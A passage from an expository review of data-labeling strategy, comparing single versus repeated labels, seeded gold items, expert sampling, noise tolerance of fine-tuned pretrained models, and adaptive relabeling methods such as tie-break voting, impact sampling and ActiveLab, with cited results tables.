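The formula counts agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when two labelers agree because they made the same mistake. In the earlier example where labelers with an accuracy of 0.70 are all right or all wrong together on half the items, they agree on 79% of items, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 0.88. Hard items also inflate the estimate, but by less. For the earlier labelers who do worse than chance on a difficult quarter of the items, the formula gives 0.76 instead of 0.70. Dawid and Skene's method has the same weakness, and so does the algorithm of Khetan and colleagues. In the latter, a model trained on photographs of murals labeled as storefronts will produce predictions that match those wrong labels.

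Shared errors raise agreement, but ambiguity lowers it. If 70% of careful people prefer one reading of an item, two of them will agree only 58% of the time, and the formula will give an accuracy of 70% even though nobody made a mistake. A plausible figure such as 73% could therefore come from a mixture of shared errors and ambiguity and have little to do with accuracy.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how to assess labelers who compare chatbot answers. Companies usually check these labelers against an expert, but the expert may have different preferences. On pairs that divide people 70 to 30, a careful labeler would match the expert 58% of the time and someone choosing at random 50%, so telling them apart takes a few hundred checks. They propose checking whether labelers make the same choice when shown a pair again. A careful labeler with a settled view nearly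 always does, while someone choosing at random does only half the time, so this takes far fewer checks. Labelers who remember their earlier choices, or who always pick the longer chatbot answer without reading, could still pass.

### Items with known answers

Seeded items are items whose answers the team already knows, mixed in with the others so that labelers can't spot them. They measure accuracy against the truth, so they can expose an error that every labeler makes. In the storefront project, a few seeded photographs of murals would reveal such an error.

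If labelers err independently and their average accuracy p is above about 0.79, 300 second labels estimate p slightly more precisely than 300 labels on seeded items, and nobody has to establish the correct answers first. Below 0.79, seeded items are more precise, and much more so for labelers close to guessing.

In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculated how many seeded items each worker should get when the answers are numbers, such as prices, and workers may be biased high or low. If the team corrects each worker's answers using the seeded items alone, the best number is about the square root of the number of items the worker does, or about 10 out of 100. If the team also uses agreement between workers, the best number falls to the number of items per worker divided by the square root of the number of items in the project. With 100 items per worker and 2,500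 in the project, that is two. But this lower number depends on a correct model of the workers. In a simulation where the model ignored the workers' biases, the best share of seeded items rose to almost half.

In their data, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all of them tended to guess too low. Comparing the students with one another could show who guessed lower than the rest, but only known prices could show that the whole group guessed too low.

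Teams often use seeded items to remove careless workers. For *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), workers identified which meanings of words such as "crane" appeared in generated images. They did 57,822 seeded tasks alongside 438,667 ordinary assignments, and 455 workers lost access for failing the seeded tasks.

Good seeded items are harder to find for chatbot answers, where people can reasonably disagree. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that seeded items should have a nearly certain answer and look just like the other items. In tests with paid workers, such questions revealed the workers' behavior better than standard survey checks that tell people which option to choose. But comparisons with a nearly certain answer are easier than most. They can help identify someone who isn't reading, but a worker's accuracy on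 them will be higher than on the close calls that make up much of the real work.

### Having an expert check a sample

A team can also have an expert judge a random sample of the finished labels, which avoids the problem of unusually easy test items. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) found that projects rarely justify the size of such samples and often make them too small. If an expert checks 50 labels and finds two errors, the estimated error rate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%.

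"On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation" recommends acceptance sampling, a technique from factory inspection, for teams that only have to accept or reject a batch of labels. For example, a team might check 100 labels and reject the batch if more than five are wrong. It would then accept about 98% of batches with a 2% error rate, but only 6% of those with a 10% error rate. By the paper's calculations, such a test can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with similar guarantees.

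A sample large enough to estimate accuracy for a whole dataset may be too small to estimate it for each group within the dataset. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes how researchers checked links between terms in biomedical texts and database entries. They kept sampling until the margin of error for overall accuracy was 5 percentage points, but the margins for individual groups of terms, such as bacteria or anatomical locations, were wider. Reaching the same margin for every group would require nearly as many checks in each large group as the overall estimate needed.

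## Does the answer change for large pretrained models?

Most of the older experiments trained each model from scratch, so everything it learned about its task came from the labels. Developers now usually start with a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns from a large body of text or images. They then fine-tune it, training it a little further on labeled examples of their task.

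Pretrained models are extremely flexible, which should favor repeated labeling, according to Lin and colleagues. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that reach near-perfect training accuracy even after researchers replace many labels with random ones. Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can match them only by memorizing each item's label. A model that has memorized a wrong label may repeat the mistake on similar items.

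Pretrained models often need few examples, which makes new items less valuable. They also tend to learn the right pattern despite random label errors, which makes cleaner labels less valuable. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Learning first, memorizing later

*Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) shows how quickly new items can lose their value. Its researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to recognize positive and negative film reviews, using 2,000, 8,000 or 24,000 labeled examples. Every run had the same number of training steps, so BERT went through the smallest set about 960 times and the largest about 80 times. It matched more than 99.5% of the training labels in every run, but its accuracy on new examples rose only modestly as the set grew. With a learning curve this flat, Sheng and colleagues' explanation would favor cleaner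 labels over more items, provided the errors do real harm. (PIXEL, a pretrained model that reads text as images, gained more from extra examples, so the curve isn't always flat.)

Random labeling errors often do less harm than one would expect for a model flexible enough to memorize them, because networks tend to learn the correct pattern first. Correct labels on similar items push the model's weights in the same direction, while random errors push them in different directions and partly cancel. Pretraining probably helps too, because a model that can already distinguish praise from complaints only has to learn which one the team labels positive.

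*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews earlier research that divides BERT's training on noisy labels into three phases. BERT learns the pattern during fitting, its performance changes little during settling, and it begins to match the wrong labels during memorization. If a team stops training before memorization, the model behaves more like one of Lin and colleagues' simple models than its size would suggest.

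Small datasets make it easy to train for too long. One dataset in *REALM* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on noisy labels, has only 450 training examples, so a run of 200 steps, a normal length for the study's other datasets, goes through them about 28 times. Every method that trained on the raw labels did worse on this dataset as training continued.

Large error rates can also overwhelm a pretrained model. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports what happened when its researchers reversed some of the labels on positive and negative Yelp reviews. The table gives each model's accuracy on a clean test set:

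| Model | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

No model lost more than four points when a fifth of the labels were wrong. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels reversed than with none, which suggests that scores can vary by a few points from run to run.

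These results give a rough idea of what voting could gain. If labelers are right 70% of the time, a majority of three reduces the error rate from 30% to about 22%, which is close to moving from the 30% column to the 20% column. Between those columns, accuracy rose by about two points for GPT-2 and nine for Qwen2, but did not rise for Llama-2. The experiment kept the number of reviews fixed, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a team would lose by labeling only a third as many.

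The fine-tuning method may also matter. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, which should limit how much the model can memorize. Earlier research in the same review found that such methods usually resist label errors better than full fine-tuning. But when the researchers compared the two on GPT-2 with 40% of labels reversed, LoRA scored 73.9% and full fine-tuning scored 75.5%.

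### Twelve thousand labels, spent two ways

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of this choice in 2021. They compared labeling 12,000 items once with labeling 4,000 items three times and taking the majority vote. To simulate each option, they drew labels at random from existing datasets that had several human labels per item.

The four tasks were recognizing offensive posts, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, classifying the sentiment of reviews, and finding the answer to a question in a news article. The largest model, DeBERTa-XLarge, had 750 million weights and was among the best of its time at understanding language, though it is far smaller than current models. The others were DistilRoBERTa, with 82 million weights, and a small network that used FastText, which represents a text by its words, ignoring their order.

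Single labeling beat majority voting in all 11 combinations of model and task (FastText couldn't do question answering). With DeBERTa-XLarge, single labeling scored 86.0 to majority voting's 84.5 on offensive posts, 87.4 to 86.1 on sentence pairs, 72.7 to 71.2 on sentiment, and 50.3 to 47.9 on question answering.

Chen and colleagues also tested four ways of handling label errors during training, all with one label per item:

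- An adaptation layer is an extra layer of the network that learns how often labelers mistake each answer for each other answer. Developers remove it once training is over.
- A crowd layer does the same for each labeler separately.
- Forward correction builds a similar table of mistakes into the penalty that the model minimizes.
- Bootstrapping gradually mixes the model's own predictions into the labels it trains on.

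A further approach was to label 10,000 items once and then buy two more labels for each of the 1,000 that looked most likely to be wrong. The version that worked best picked the items whose labels the model found hardest to fit, measured before it had begun to memorize them. These are the average scores across models:

| Training data | Offensive posts | Sentence pairs | Sentiment | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
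| 12,000 items, one label | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 items, majority of three | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| One label, adaptation layer | 81.8 | 59.2 | 61.1 | – |
| One label, crowd layer | 81.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | – |
| One label, forward correction | 81.2 | 58.8 | 61.4 | – |
| One label, bootstrapping | 81.2 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 28.6 |
| 10,000 items, 1,000 suspicious ones relabeled | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |
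| 12,000 items, final dataset labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 62.0 | 30.1 |

The last row helps to explain why voting lost. Voting gained less from more accurate labels than it lost by covering fewer items. The datasets' final labels are mostly majorities of three or five votes, so they are about as accurate as the labels in the second row. The gap between those two rows, 1.6 to 3.2 points, therefore comes mainly from having 12,000 items instead of 4,000. Replacing single labels with final ones on all 12,000 items gains only 0.5 to 1.5 points.

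Some of the individual comparisons are weak. Each score is an average of three runs, and single runs typically varied by about 1.5 points on sentiment and 4.5 on questions, so any single difference on those tasks could be due to chance. The results for offensive posts and sentence pairs are more reliable, because runs varied by only about half a point. The two smaller models also did poorly on some tasks. DistilRoBERTa scored below 50 on sentence pairs, where guessing would get about 33, and around 7 on questions.

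Model flexibility made no obvious difference. Voting lowered DeBERTa-XLarge's score by 1.3 to 2.4 points and FastText's by 0.8 to 1.6, whereas Lin and colleagues' results would suggest that having fewer, cleaner items should reduce the larger model's score less.

The methods for handling errors improved little on plain training with single labels. Chen and colleagues suspected that such methods look better in research papers because those papers often test them on artificial errors. When Chen's team replaced the human errors in the sentiment data with random ones drawn from a fixed table, bootstrapping scored 57.0, plain training 56.6 and majority voting 55.2. On a dataset with 28 possible answers, mostly emotions, forward correction scored lower than plain training, and majority voting again scored lowest.

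Relabeling suspicious items did slightly better than single labeling on all four tasks, but the gain depended on which items were relabeled. When Chen and colleagues relabeled 1,000 items at random, DistilRoBERTa did worse on every task than it did with 12,000 single labels.

### Other comparisons at equal cost

In another experiment, repeated labeling did slightly better. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to judge sentence pairs with a budget of only 1,000 labels. Two labels on each of 500 pairs gave an accuracy of 61.4%, compared with 60.2% for one label on each of 1,000 pairs. The test set had 500 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about two points. Zhang and colleagues don't expect repeated labeling to win in every setting.

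Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with 150,000 labels. Replacing 5,000 of the single labels with ten labels on each of 500 pairs raised accuracy from 57.8% to 64.6% when the model trained on those 500 pairs last, but only to 58.4% when they shuffled all the training data together. The 500 pairs came from the same unusually ambiguous collection as the test pairs, while the single labels came from ordinary training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on pairs like those in the test.

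Few newer experiments compare different numbers of labels per item at equal cost, and those that fine-tune current large language models are especially hard to find. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) says that how to divide a budget between items and labels is an open question. Kohli fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa with 86 million weights on 2,179 sentence pairs, each with 100 human labels. Training on the majority answers gave 76.9% accuracy and training on the full vote shares gave 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote shares did help the model predict how people's labels would split. *Unveiling the Multi-Annotation Process* (2023) found that a model can reach its best performance with fewer labels per item than the full budget allows.

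Other recent work splits the budget differently. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), for example, divides it between two stages of training. The closest recent parallel is *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a study of search engines. It compares marking one relevant passage for every search query with marking two, three or four passages for proportionally fewer queries. The system ranked relevant passages higher as the labels covered more queries. The parallel is loose because a second relevant passage adds new information, whereas a second opinion on the same passage mostly checks the first.

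### Boxes on old documents and chest X-rays

The best choice can also differ between two datasets with the same kind of task. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (Tschirschwitz, Benz and colleagues, 2023) studied object detection, in which labelers draw a box around each object in an image and name the object. Here, one label means all the boxes one person draws on one image.

To merge such labels, a program first has to match boxes from different people that mark the same object, usually by how much they overlap. It can then average the boxes' positions and choose the object's name by vote. It also needs a rule for a box that only one person drew, which may be a mistake or may mark a real object that the others missed.

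The first dataset, TexBiG, consists of pages from historical documents, on which labelers marked elements of the layout. The second, VinDr-CXR, consists of chest X-rays on which radiologists marked abnormalities. Tschirschwitz and colleagues trained detection networks on different divisions of the labels, with five random versions of each. They scored the networks by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding the right objects in the right places:

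| Dataset | Images × labels per image | Total labels | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,922 × 1 | 1,922 | 42.7 |
| Documents | 966 × 2 | about 1,922 | 41.1 |
| Documents | 1,922 × 2 | 3,844 | 41.9 |
| X-rays | 15,000 × 1 | 15,000 | 13.4 |
| X-rays | 7,500 × 2 | 15,000 | 13.5 |
| X-rays | 5,000 × 3 | 15,000 | 13.4 |
| X-rays | 15,000 × 2 | 30,000 | 14.8 |
| X-rays | 10,000 × 3 | 30,000 | 14.7 |

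On the documents, labeling more pages worked better than labeling pages twice, and a second label on every page didn't help even when it doubled the cost. On the X-rays, splitting the labels differently between new X-rays and repeats made practically no difference at either budget, but more labels improved the results.

Tschirschwitz and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to how closely the labelers agreed. The labelers of the documents had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, so second labels had few errors to correct. The radiologists' alpha was 0.79 overall, but most of that agreement came from X-rays on which nobody marked anything. On the 29% of X-rays with at least one box, alpha was only 0.29. Extra labels therefore had many more errors to correct, and correcting them made up for having fewer images.

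The number of objects per image may matter too. A page has about 11 marked elements on average, so dropping it loses many examples, while most of the X-rays have none. Two datasets aren't enough to separate these explanations, especially since the researchers also used different networks for each.

### Many weak labels or a few accurate ones

Instead of repeating labels, a team can pay an expert for more accurate ones. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied how to divide a budget between accurate labels at a notional $1 each and weak ones at $0.10. The accurate labels were the datasets' own answers. The weak labels came from a small language model with half a billion weights, fine-tuned on each task.

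They used yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, such as science questions and judgments about everyday situations. For each budget, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, first on weak labels and then on accurate labels for different items. They held back some labels to decide when to stop training and counted those toward the budget.

The best division depended on the budget:

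- At $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels, because 64 accurate labels are too few to train the model well.
- Between about $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. The weak labels taught the model most of the task, after which a dollar spent on accurate labels gained more.
- From about $1,024, it was best to spend all or nearly all the money on accurate labels.

On three of the tasks, the best division of the budget between weak and accurate labels gave an average accuracy of 70% at $65, 77% at $257, 82% at $1,025 and 87% at $4,097. At $257, about 90% of the labels were weak (roughly 1,200 weak and 135 accurate), and the money was split about evenly between the two kinds. Showing the model two weakly labeled examples along with each question raised accuracy at $65 from 70% to 75%, at almost no extra cost.

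Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On a set of exam questions, 1,024 accurate labels weren't reliably enough for Llama-3 8B, but 256 were enough to bring out most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepted, though OpenAI's extra training may have made these questions especially easy for it. Mallen and Belrose interpret such results as elicitation, meaning that fine-tuning brings out knowledge the model already had. If a few examples are enough to specify the task, it makes sense to pay for correct ones.

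The switch to accurate labels at large budgets is the opposite of what Lin and colleagues found, and it conflicts with the squared-signal measure. By that measure, ten weak labels are worth more than one accurate label at any budget, as long as the weak labels are right more than about 66% of the time. But the measure applies only to random errors, which cancel out as labels accumulate. The small model's errors partly follow patterns, so they don't fully cancel out.

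For the same reason, repeated labels resemble the accurate labels in this experiment only under favorable conditions. The majority vote of nine independent labelers who are each right 70% of the time would be right 90% of the time. At $0.10 a label, the nine labels would cost $0.90 and be a fair substitute for a $1 expert. But a majority of three would be right only 78% of the time, and labeling an item nine times with the same small model would be no better than labeling it once. The experiment is evidence for buying some better labels, but not for voting.

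### Errors that a model can learn

A pretrained model's tolerance of errors doesn't extend to mistakes that labelers share. If labelers take murals for storefronts, a capable model will learn to do the same, because it can easily recognize a mural. The same number of random errors might do it little harm.

Stopping early would probably not help much, because the model can learn this rule along with the correct ones, without memorizing individual labels. A more capable model might do worse if it is better at learning what the labelers do.

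Experiments with BERT fit this distinction. According to the review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, BERT performs well despite artificial random errors but does much worse when errors depend on the content of the item, as human errors often do. Pretrained models' tolerance of random errors is therefore a weak reason to accept a single label from a labeler who repeats the same mistake.

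Removing such a labeler can help more than either strategy. Tschirschwitz and colleagues divided the people who labeled the documents into four groups and left out one group at a time. The network did best, with an average precision of 44.1, when they left out the group that had drawn 38% of the boxes. This beat the average score for any division of the full set of labels, but they found which group to leave out only by trying all four.

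Language models used as labelers have the same weakness. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) studies how well people and language models predict a particular group's judgment of an item. Repeated answers from one language model hardly varied, so averaging them helped only a little. A single answer from the model was about as accurate as the average of three to five labels from members of the group. With more labels than that, the group's average was more accurate, because individual differences kept averaging out while the model's bias remained.

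## Which items deserve another label?

Nearly all the strategies so far give every item the same number of labels. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, three votes on every text worked worse than single labeling, but relabeling only the most suspicious texts worked slightly better. A second label can therefore be worth buying for some items even when it isn't for all of them, though finding those items is difficult.

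### A third label only to break a tie

The simplest adaptive rule needs no model. The team buys two labels for each item, and a third only if the first two differ, which always gives the same answer as a majority of three. Two labelers with accuracy p differ with probability 2p(1−p), so the average cost per item, in labels, is

$$2 + 2p(1-p).$$

At p = 0.7, this takes an average of 2.42 labels per photograph instead of 3, so a budget of 3,000 labels covers about 1,240 photographs instead of 1,000. By the squared-signal measure, these photographs provide about 400 units of evidence (1,240 × 0.568²), compared with 323 for three votes on every photograph and 480 for single labeling.

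Single labeling still wins when items are free, but the tie-break rule makes repetition worthwhile at much lower item costs. The table shows how many times as much as a label an item must cost before each kind of repetition beats single labeling:

| Labeler accuracy p | Labels per item with the tie-break rule | Break-even cost ratio, always three labels | Break-even cost ratio, tie-break rule |
|---|---|---|---|
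| 0.6 | 2.48 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 0.7 | 2.42 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 2.32 | 1.7 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 2.18 | 4.1 | 2.0 |

A team that needs a correct record of each item can go further and keep buying labels until one answer leads by two votes. At p = 0.7 this takes 3.45 labels per item on average, and the leading answer is right 84.5% of the time. Five labels on every item cost more and give 83.7%. (The price of any such rule is waiting, since the team has to see some labels before it can order the rest.)

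### Why divided votes are a poor guide

A team that already has several votes per item and can afford more could collect them for the items with the most evenly divided votes. In 2008 simulations by Sheng and colleagues, this helped at first but in the long run produced worse labels than giving every item the same number of votes.

Suppose labelers are right 60% of the time and an item has 600 votes for yes and 400 for no. That is exactly the split to expect when the correct answer is yes, so the answer is practically certain. But the rule keeps buying labels for the item because its votes are divided. Three labelers of this accuracy will all be wrong on 6.4% of items, and the rule never buys more labels for those items because the votes are unanimous.

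Sheng and colleagues replaced the split with an estimate of the probability that the majority is wrong. They begin by treating every possible share of yes votes, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After a votes for yes and b for no, the share has a Beta(a + 1, b + 1) distribution, a standard curve that narrows as votes accumulate. The score is the probability that the true share lies on the other side of one half from the majority:

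| Votes | Label-uncertainty score |
|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 to 0 | 0.06 |
| 6 to 4 | 0.27 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.02 |
| 600 to 400 | less than one in a billion |

The last three rows have the same split of labels, but the score falls as the number of labels grows. A team can calculate the score without knowing p, but this makes the score too optimistic when labelers are poor. At p = 0.6, with both answers equally common, a unanimous vote of three is wrong 23% of the time, rather than the 6% given by the score.

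### Using the model to find wrong labels

A wrong label often conflicts with the labels on similar items, and a model trained on all of them can detect the conflict. Suppose a model is right on 80% of the photographs, labelers are right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated. The label and the model's prediction will differ on 38% of the photographs. On those photographs, 63% of the labels are wrong, compared with about 10% where the two agree. Relabeling photographs where the two differ therefore finds a wrong label about twice as often as relabeling at random.

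Sheng and colleagues used a related signal, model uncertainty. They trained ten decision trees, averaged the trees' probabilities for yes, and scored each item by how close the average was to 50%. They also combined this score with the label-uncertainty score by multiplying the two and taking the square root. The combined score is low if either part is low, so an item with a dozen identical votes gets low priority for another label, however unsure the trees are about it.

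In the comparison, every training item started with three labels and each strategy bought further labels two at a time. These are the average accuracies of the resulting decision trees at p = 0.6, over 12 datasets and all stages of labeling:

| How the strategy chose items to relabel | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Round-robin (the same number for every item) | 73.65% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.35% |
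| Model uncertainty | 78.77% |
| Both combined | 79.46% |

The combined score beat round-robin on all 12 datasets. Model uncertainty alone was less reliable. It was the best strategy on three datasets but did worse than round-robin on two. When labelers were right 80% of the time, the combined score still improved the labels faster than round-robin, but model uncertainty alone no longer did.

The ranking of the strategies is more informative than their accuracies. On six of the 12 datasets, even the best strategy averaged lower accuracy than a model would by always giving the more common answer, though the averages include early stages, when the labels were still poor. None of the four strategies could label new items, so the experiment shows how to choose items to relabel but not whether to relabel instead of labeling new ones.

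### New items or old ones?

*Re-Active Learning* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2016) examines that choice. It starts from active learning, in which a program picks the items that people should label next. The most popular method, uncertainty sampling, picks the item for which the model's probabilities are closest to even. Ordinary active learning never picks the same item twice, so the researchers tried allowing repeats.

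The result was often an endless loop. An item that already has a label may still be the most uncertain one because it lies close to the model's boundary. If another labeler gives the same answer, the merged labels in the training data don't change, so retraining produces the same model. The item is then still the most uncertain, and the program requests another label for it.

Expected error reduction, a more elaborate method, can also get stuck on one item. It estimates how much each possible label would reduce the model's error. A first label on a new item may appear to make the model slightly worse for a while, whereas a sixth label on an item with five identical ones would change nothing. The method therefore ranks the sixth label higher, and the program picks the old item again and again.

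Lin and colleagues proposed impact sampling, which measures how much a label could change the model. For each candidate item, the program does the following:

1. It trains one copy of the model as if the next label were yes, and another as if it were no.
2. It counts the share of predictions that change in each case.
3. It combines the two shares into a single impact, and requests a label for the item with the highest impact.

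Taking the larger of the two shares worked better than weighting each share by the probability of getting that label. A model trained on noisy labels can give badly wrong probabilities, so with weighting, the program may pass over an item because the model assigned too low a probability to the label that would matter.

Another adjustment handles items that need more than one new label to change their answer. If an item has two votes for yes, one vote for no can't reverse the majority, so the item's impact would be zero. The program instead trains the model as if the answer had already changed, then divides the impact by the number of labels needed to change it. If reversing the answer would take three labels and alter 6% of predictions, the item's impact is 2% per label, so it would rank above a new item whose first label could alter only 1%.

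The researchers tested these methods on simulated data with 90 features, using logistic regression, labelers who were right 75% of the time and a budget of 1,000 labels. Impact sampling with both adjustments produced the most accurate models on average across 250 datasets. With only 10 features, all the strategies did about equally well.

They also tried uncertainty sampling, applying a fixed relabeling rule to each item it picked. With 90 features, the tie-break rule did better than single labels, and a best-of-five vote that stopped at three matching answers did better still. Longer votes did worse. The best rule varied with the number of features in a way that was hard to predict.

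The results with human labels were mixed. On 2,000 sentences that Mechanical Turk workers had checked for statements of where someone was born, impact sampling clearly beat the alternatives. On 3,937 galaxy images labeled by volunteers, its lead was small enough to be due to chance.

Impact sampling also takes a lot of computing, because it retrains the model twice for every candidate. Lin and colleagues therefore considered at most seven candidates at a time. Even so, choosing 1,000 sentences took over seven hours, or about 26 seconds each, roughly as long as a person would need to label one. Retraining a large neural network after every label would be impractical.

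### One score for labeled and unlabeled items

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, describe a cheaper method that retrains the model only once per batch of labels. It gives every item, labeled or not, a score for how likely its current answer is to be correct, and requests labels for the items with the lowest scores. For a labeled item, the score is a weighted average:

$$s = \frac{w_M\,m + \bar w\,\frac{1}{K} + \sum_j w_j\,a_j}{w_M + \bar w + \sum_j w_j}.$$

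Here m is the model's probability for the current answer, and $a_j$ is the probability implied by labeler j's label. The weights $w_M$ and $w_j$ reflect how reliable the model and each labeler seem to be. The term 1/K is the probability from a uniform guess among K possible answers. It has the weight $\bar w$ of an average labeler and lowers the scores of items with few labels. For an unlabeled item, the sum over labelers is zero and the current answer is the model's most probable answer.

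Take a yes-or-no question on which the model gives its favored answer a probability of 70%. If all the weights are equal and a label implies a probability of 80%, the scores are:

| Labels so far | Score |
|---|---|
| One, agreeing with the model | 0.67 |
| None | 0.60 |
| One, contradicting the model | 0.53 |
| Ten, split five to five | 0.52 |

A new photograph thus takes priority over one whose label the model supports, but not over one whose label the model contradicts.

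The last row is a problem. Goh and Mueller intend the method to skip items on which many labelers have disagreed, because one more label would help little. With ten possible answers, the formula does this reasonably well, since a pure guess is worth only 0.1 and new items score much lower. With two possible answers, a pure guess is worth 0.5, so an item with many conflicting labels stays near the top of the list.

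Goh and Mueller tested when relabeling helps, using a dataset in which a model chooses one of four directions for a robot from its sensor readings. They started with 500 labeled items and 1,500 unlabeled ones, and collected labels in batches of 100 from simulated labelers with various error rates. One strategy could only label new items, choosing those with the most uncertain predictions, while ActiveLab could also relabel old ones. ActiveLab's models were at least as accurate at every error rate, and the gap widened as the error rate rose. Goh and Mueller conclude that relabeling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong.

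They present this as contrary to the 2014 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that relabeling often does worse than labeling new items. Both results can hold, because Lin and colleagues capped the number of votes at the same level for every item in a strategy. The robot experiment also changed both the option to relabel and the method of choosing new items, so some of the gain may come from the choice of items. The simulated errors were random, and relabeling corrects random errors best.

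### Asking the same expert again

In specialized fields, a team may have only one expert. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Al Forhad and Shi, 2026) proposes spending part of the budget on showing that expert some items again. In a preliminary test, that part was 20%.

They worry that a wrong label does more damage under active learning than under random selection, because active learning picks the items with the most influence on the model's decision boundary. In their preliminary test, active learning did better than random selection when labels were clean but worse when they were noisy.

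Their method treats a label as suspicious if the item lies close to the boundary between answers or if the label conflicts with those of similar items. The emphasis shifts from the first criterion to the second as training goes on, and no item goes back to the expert more than three times. With 30% of labels wrong, the method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 88% when the expert relabeled random items and 91% with ActiveLab. By then it had corrected 39% of the wrong labels, while random relabeling had corrected 11%. On the CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 47%, compared with 43% for random relabeling.

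They also tested errors that resemble human confusions, such as taking a 7 for a 1. The table gives accuracy on the digits after different numbers of labeling rounds:

| Strategy | Round 25 | Round 35 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relabeling | 47.9% | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| Random relabeling | 58.4% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| ActiveLab | 72.8% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
| Deep Active Re-Labeling | 68.2% | 81.9% | 84.9% |

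Relabeling any items helped a great deal here, and relabeling well-chosen items helped more. The difference between the two best methods is small, and ActiveLab led for part of the run.

All these gains depend on the simulated expert's errors being independent, even when it relabels the same item. Al Forhad and Shi defend this assumption by pointing out that one expert with a given error rate is equivalent to a pool of labelers with the same average error rate. That is true of the average, but an expert who reads a badly written 7 as a 1 will probably do so again, in which case relabeling doesn't correct the error.

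Their mathematical argument is also too optimistic. They model the number of wrong labels with a Poisson distribution, a formula for counts of rare events, but keep its average at the error rate of a single label however many labels an item has received. With an error rate of 30%, this gives a 0.3% chance of three wrong labels. If three labels are independent, the chance that all are wrong is 2.7%, and the chance that at least two are wrong is 21.6%.

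### How much can adaptive labeling save?

Theorists have studied adaptive labeling mainly for a fixed list of items that all need correct answers. In the model of Karger, Oh and Shah (2011), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, all items are equally hard, while workers differ in accuracy and nobody can call a good one back. Let q be the average of (2p − 1)² over the workers. To keep the share of wrong answers below ε, a team needs a number of labels per item proportional to

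$$\frac{1}{q}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

whether it assigns all the labels in advance or decides as it goes. In the worst case, adaptive assignment can reduce the total only by a constant factor.

A constant factor, such as the tie-break rule's 19% saving at p = 0.7 or a halving of the bill, can matter a lot to a team with a budget. The proofs don't determine this constant. At q = 0.16 and a target error of 5%, they show that 738 labels per item are enough for a large project with a fixed plan, and that fewer than about 7 can fail.

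Karger and colleagues also give a case where adaptive assignment does far better than a fixed plan. Suppose 30% of workers are always right and the rest guess. The team gives a group of 30 yes-or-no items to one new worker after another until two of them agree on every item. Two guessers would agree on all 30 about once in a billion pairs, so the answers are almost certainly right, and the process takes fewer than seven workers on average. A fixed plan with ten workers per item would leave 2.8% of the items with only guessers. But the adaptive method requires perfect workers, since two people who are each right 95% of the time would agree on all 30 items only about 5% of the time.

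The savings are larger when some items are harder than others. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing*, describe each item by the probability θ that a perfectly reliable worker would label it yes. The number of labels an item needs is proportional to 1/(2θ − 1)². To reach a low error rate, a fixed plan has to give every item as many labels as the hardest ones need because it doesn't adjust for difficulty, while an adaptive plan needs only the average of the items' requirements.

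For example, if a third of the items need one unit of labels, a third need 4 and a third need 16, a fixed plan must buy 16 units for every item, even though the average need is 7. Khetan and Oh's method approaches this average by working in rounds. It buys a few labels for every item, settles those with clear answers, and buys more for the rest. In a simulation with these proportions and 1,800 items, the fixed plan needed 360 labels per item to reduce the error rate to 0.2%, and their method needed about 180.

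Those numbers are so high because 70% of the simulated workers guessed and a third of the items were very hard. To use the method, a team also has to know in advance roughly how many items there are at each level of difficulty, which teams starting a new project seldom do.

### When ambiguous items absorb the budget

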